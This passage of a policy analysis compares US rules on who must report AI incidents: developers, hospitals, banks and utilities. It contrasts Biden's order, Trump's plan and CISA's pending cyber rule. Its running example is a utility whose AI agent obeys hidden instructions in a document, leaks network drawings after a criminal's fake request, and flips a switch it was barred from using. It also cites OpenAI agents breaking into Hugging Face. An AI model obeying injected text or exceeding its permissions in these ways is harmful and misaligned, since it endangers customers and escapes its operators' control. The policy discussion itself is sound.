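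Candid reporting also exposes companies to legal risk. Hoefer points out that a useful report sets out what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, and a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. This gives the administration's case some support, since a company required to report might disclose as little as the law allowed, but without a requirement it might report nothing. CISA's playbook for industry partners describes some protections for the information they share, which partly address this risk.

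CNAS (2025) criticized the plan more broadly in November 2025, calling it an ambitious foundation but a "high-level blueprint" that left open who would carry it out and under what authority. The task force ran into the lack of clear authority eleven months later, when it demanded reports with no statute authorizing it to do so.

Cooperation also requires enough officials to read the reports and help the companies that send them. CISA is central to the plan, and Cybersecurity Dive described its workforce as depleted. Andersen replied that the agency was working with the Department of Homeland Security on a hiring initiative.

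The administration's comparison with cybersecurity also weakens its position, because that field has been moving away from purely voluntary reporting. In 2022, Congress ordered a regulation that would require many operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Andersen told the same reporters that CISA expected to have news about the regulation soon.

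## Whether deployers should report

The cyber regulation that CISA is finishing would require many hospitals, banks and utilities to report serious attacks to the federal government. Neither Biden's order nor Trump's plan put a comparable duty on private organisations that use AI. Both set rules for federal agencies, which are large deployers themselves, but left reporting by private deployers voluntary.

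### What the two policies ask of deployers

Biden's order came closest to deployer reporting in health care. Section 8(b)(iv) gave the Department of Health and Human Services a year to set up a safety programme with Patient Safety Organizations, which collect voluntary, confidential reports of medical errors from hospitals. The programme had to establish a common way of identifying clinical errors that result from AI, and specifications for a central repository of incidents that harmed patients, caregivers or others.

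A hospital whose AI tool had missed a tumour could have contributed the case, but the section did not require it to. The one-year period ended in late October 2024, less than three months before Trump revoked the order.

The order also commissioned a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI, which NIST published in 2024. Incident disclosure was one of its four main subjects, along with governance, content provenance and testing before deployment. The guide advised organisations to report incidents where the law already required it, as with breaches of health privacy and crashes of automated vehicles, but created no new reporting duties for deployers.

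Federal agencies had firmer rules. In March 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-24-10, which required agencies to monitor any AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and to stop using it if they could not reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A second memo, M-24-18, directed agencies to have their vendors report serious AI incidents and malfunctions to them.

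Trump's budget office replaced both memos in April 2025. M-25-21 merged the two categories into one, "high-impact" AI, and kept agencies' duties to test and monitor these systems and to stop using them if necessary. M-25-22, on purchasing, puts more weight on competition, data rights and avoiding dependence on one vendor. An agency can still require incident reports from a vendor in the contract.

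Under a contract like that, the developer warns the deployer. The town utility would want the same promise, so that it would learn quickly if another customer's agent had obeyed instructions hidden in a document, but it has far less bargaining power than a federal department.

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA mentions deployers in one sentence, which says the practices "may also apply to deployers of such SI agents," meaning highly capable agents that work on long tasks with little supervision. A hospital's appointment chatbot would probably not qualify. The utility's agent might, if it worked through a night of repairs alone. Some of the practices, such as giving an agent access only to the systems it needs and being able to shut it off quickly, suit the utility at least as well as the developer, because the utility decides which switches the agent can reach.

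IR 8621, NIST's November report on the May workshop, covers gaps in preparedness and the roles of the organisations that manage incidents, but leaves the division of responsibilities to future work. In March, a separate NIST report on monitoring deployed AI (NIST, 2026) had recorded repeated calls for guidance, including on incident monitoring. Deployers would be among the main users of such guidance.

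### Sector rules that already reach deployers

Some deployers must already report certain AI failures under rules that Congress or a regulator wrote for medical devices, cars or computer systems in general.

| Rule | Which deployers report | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical-device reporting | Hospitals, nursing homes and similar facilities | Deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused | 10 working days |
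| Automated-vehicle crash order, as amended in June 2025 | Companies named in the order, including fleet operators | Crashes on public roads with the system in use | 5 days for the most serious; monthly for lesser ones |
| Bank incident rule | Banks | Computer failures or attacks that seriously disrupt the bank | 36 hours |
| Cyber incident rule (pending) | Many critical infrastructure operators | Substantial cyber incidents; ransom payments | 72 hours; 24 hours |

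Under the medical-device rule, a hospital must report a death to both the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer. The manufacturer investigates and normally has 30 days to report to the FDA. The hospital doesn't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, although the manufacturer may have to. The rule applies only if the AI counts as a medical device. Software that reads scans usually counts, but a general chatbot that a doctor uses to help write a discharge letter usually doesn't.

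The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's crash order covers crashes in which the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, whether or not the software was at fault. The 2025 amendment extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five. A private motorist with a driver-assistance system does not have to report under the order, because the manufacturer does.

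The bank rule covers failures that no attacker caused, such as a botched software upgrade that locks customers out, so a bank could already have to report an AI malfunction with the same effect. The rule also requires banks' technology suppliers to warn them of serious disruptions.

The cyber incident rule, which Congress ordered in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, would reach the most organisations. The statute sets the deadlines (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026), but CISA has to define who must report and what counts as a substantial incident. It proposed definitions in 2024 and held more town halls in June 2026. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026) read the town halls as a sign that the final text may differ from the proposal on key issues.

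CISA missed its September target. It sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). The rule was still awaiting review on 10 November, when Mascellino (2026) described changes to CISA's existing reporting form in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. The form now asks for details from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which should help officials compare intrusions. The addition is of little use to a utility whose agent misread a sensor, because without an attacker there is no technique to enter.

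### Three positions on who should report

One option is to require incident reports only from developers. California's and New York's laws on frontier models do this, covering the companies that train the models but not the hospitals and utilities that use them. The federal task force has also focused on developers. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Emil Michael is working on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. The six signatories of the White House's nonbinding accord on AI safety are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, with no hospitals, banks or utilities among them. On 3 December they agreed deadlines with the task force for four of its goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control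 Deadlines* (2026).

Developers are few and well funded, and a developer can often fix a fault for all its customers at once. A government with limited staff gets more from a few developers that report well than from thousands of deployers that report poorly.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the provider and then to the authorities. In the United States, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in 2024 for a hybrid of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports, which would draw on many more people than developers employ. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, said in slides for NIST's workshop that governments deploy so much AI that they have their own interest in collecting data on accidents and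 malfunctions.

In practice, the Trump administration's position is that deployers should report only when sector rules require it or when they choose to, and many deployers seem to prefer this. *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape, 2026) reports that banking groups want the Securities and Exchange Commission to drop its rule on disclosing breaches, but want Congress to keep a law that protects confidential threat-sharing. Associations of infrastructure operators asked Congress in November to renew that law for ten years, according to *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026).

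The banks' argument is partly about publicity. A public filing warns investors, but it may also alert an attacker that the bank has noticed the attack. That is a reason to keep some reports confidential, but a weak reason to withhold them from a regulator.

### Who sees the harm and who can explain it

If only developers had to report, the government would learn about a power cut caused by a utility's AI agent only if the utility chose to tell the developer. This is the best argument for including deployers, and it gets stronger as more of the harm happens in ordinary use rather than in developers' tests.

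Deployers also miss many incidents. In 2025 the health department's inspector general found that hospitals had failed to capture half of the harm events among hospitalised Medicare patients. Harm from a wrong dose given on an AI tool's advice can look much like an ordinary complication, and a legal duty to report would not help staff tell the two apart.

Responsibility for diagnosing a failure is harder to assign, because neither the utility nor the developer has all the evidence. Supporters of developer-only reporting can reasonably argue that a utility would mostly be guessing at why a model failed.

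But a deployer can file a first report without knowing the cause. A hospital has to report a death that a device may have caused, and the manufacturer then investigates. A robotaxi company has to report a serious crash that happens while its driving system is on, even if another driver ran a red light. An AI rule could work the same way, for example by requiring utilities to report any sizeable outage that happens shortly after an AI agent has operated their equipment. The developer could then compare the reports and notice that a dozen utilities had the same fault, a pattern none of them could have discovered alone.

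How much each party should report also depends on how the government wants to use the information. Officials need the utility's call, however incomplete, to send help during an emergency, and the developer's analysis to get the model fixed. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that policymakers need to tie cyber reporting to its public purposes to harmonise it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds little guidance on how to divide these reporting tasks for AI and draws on other industries' experience for a framework.

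### Duplicate reports and small organisations

The Commerce Department expected at most 15 companies to make the AI model disclosures required under Biden's order. CISA estimated in 2024 that its proposed cyber incident reporting rule would cover 316,244 organisations. A general duty on AI deployers could cover even more, because it would extend beyond critical infrastructure.

Many of these organisations already report incidents. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how a single cyber incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. In *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*, Geller (2026) writes that representatives of three infrastructure sectors told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that conflicting and redundant rules made their jobs much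 harder. During an outage, the paperwork may fall to an engineer who should be restoring power.

The 2022 act offers a partial remedy by letting an operator skip the report to CISA if it has already sent substantially similar information to another federal agency on a similar timetable and the two agencies have an agreement to share it. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, as quoted in Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

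Lawmakers could also exempt small deployers. The device rule leaves out doctors' offices, and CISA's proposal would leave out many small businesses. But small deployers are often the least able to notice a fault or press a supplier to fix it. A rural hospital with no AI specialist might be the best source of evidence about how a product fails without expert supervision. A short notice to the developer and the sector's regulator, limited to serious harm, would take such a hospital much less work than a full investigation. The burden of reporting is a good reason not to require a developer's report from every deployer, but it is a weak reason to excuse them from sending a one-page factual account of a death.

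### Whether liability deters candour

Deployers face the same legal risk that makes developers wary of candid reports. The AI Incident Database's slides call accident data politically challenging because the records that improve a product's safety also bear on who is liable for its defects.

Congress has already limited the legal risk of reporting cyber incidents. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, nobody can sue a company merely for filing a report, the report can't be used as evidence, and regulators face limits on using it for enforcement. The underlying facts can still be investigated, so reporting a break-in doesn't protect a company from the consequences of a negligent decision.

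A separate law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies that share specified threat information with each other or the government, but it expires on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). If it lapses, a utility would have to consult its lawyers before warning its neighbours about a hidden instruction.

Protection for deployers that report incidents can go too far. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. Cruise's first reports to the safety agency left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The case shows that a legal duty to report does not guarantee candour, but the duty gave the agency grounds to punish the omission, which it would not have had under a voluntary scheme.

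The task force took up liability on 12 November 2026, and accounts of its recommendation conflict. According to an unnamed official cited in *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, officials urged agencies to limit enforcement for 12 months or more so that AI companies would report serious incidents. The article calls this a reversal because the task force had threatened developers with unspecified consequences a month earlier. Marchive (2026), in *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix*, likewise describes the recommendation as leniency for AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks.

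According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank whose account is summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the task force asked for at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" for companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. It also wanted less duplication in reporting rules and stronger protection for infrastructure operators from punitive action. Constantin and EconoTimes, both drawing on Reuters, also describe efforts to let infrastructure operators come forward without fear of legal consequences.

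The think tank's account is more detailed and plainly covers attacked companies, but its wording could cover developers too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, both companies had an incident that they could have reported voluntarily and in good faith. The dispute matters because relief for victims and relief for developers have different consequences. Protecting Hugging Face would encourage a victim to ask for help, while protecting OpenAI might bring out more facts but would also weaken a developer's reason to contain its agents.

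The task force can only make recommendations. EconoTimes describes the measures the task force discussed as possible approaches, not as an adopted rule or a new legal protection. Leniency from federal agencies would not stop a customer from suing, and 12 months is short compared with most lawsuits, so a cautious lawyer at the utility might still advise against reporting.

### Whom the bills in Congress would bind

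Two Senate bills from September 2025 would place more responsibility on developers than on deployers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers of advanced systems take part in a federal testing programme and supply information about their models. A hospital that bought such a system would have no obligations under it. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Hawley, would let people sue developers over defective AI products, and would hold deployers liable mainly when they had substantially modified or misused a product. Deployers would have a reason to keep good records of a failure, if only to show that the developer was at fault, but no duty to send them to the government.

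Other proposals also concentrate on technology companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Some senators have proposed limiting cyber liability and state enforcement against major technology firms. The Electronic Privacy Information Center opposes these limits in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, citing the threats that come with the rapid rollout of AI. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

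### The utility's case under each policy

The table lists four events at the town utility. The last column uses CISA's 2024 proposal, because the final text is not yet public, and assumes that the rule covers the utility. The proposal would cover even a small utility below its size limit if that utility already has certain federal reporting duties for electricity companies.

| Event | Biden's 2023 order | Trump's plan and the October guidance | Cyber rule, as proposed |
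|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal's false repair request makes the agent send out network drawings | No report from the utility | The utility may warn CISA and other companies | The utility reports within 72 hours if the loss of confidential data is substantial |
| The agent misreads a sensor and cuts power to a street | No report from the utility | The utility may tell the developer or an agency | Probably no report, since the agent used a switch it had permission to use |
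| The agent operates a switch that the utility had put off limits, and homes lose power | No report from the utility | The utility may notify the government of a control incident | Unclear; it depends on whether the agent's act counts as "without lawful authority" |
| An engineer cancels the agent's command in time | No report from the utility | The utility may share a near-miss | No report, since nothing was actually jeopardised |

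Biden's order would have required the same model disclosures from the developer whatever happened at the utility. Under the current approach, the task force demands incident disclosures from the developer but not the utility. The cyber rule would require the utility to report the theft of the drawings, though it could have the developer or a security firm file on its behalf.

Existing electricity rules close a small part of the gap. Utilities must alert the Department of Energy within an hour if a cyber event interrupts the electrical system, and within six hours if more than 50,000 customers lose power for an hour or longer. If an AI agent misread a sensor and blacked out a city, the utility would therefore have to report the outage. But utilities might never have to report the outages if an agent blacked out one street a week in each of a hundred towns.
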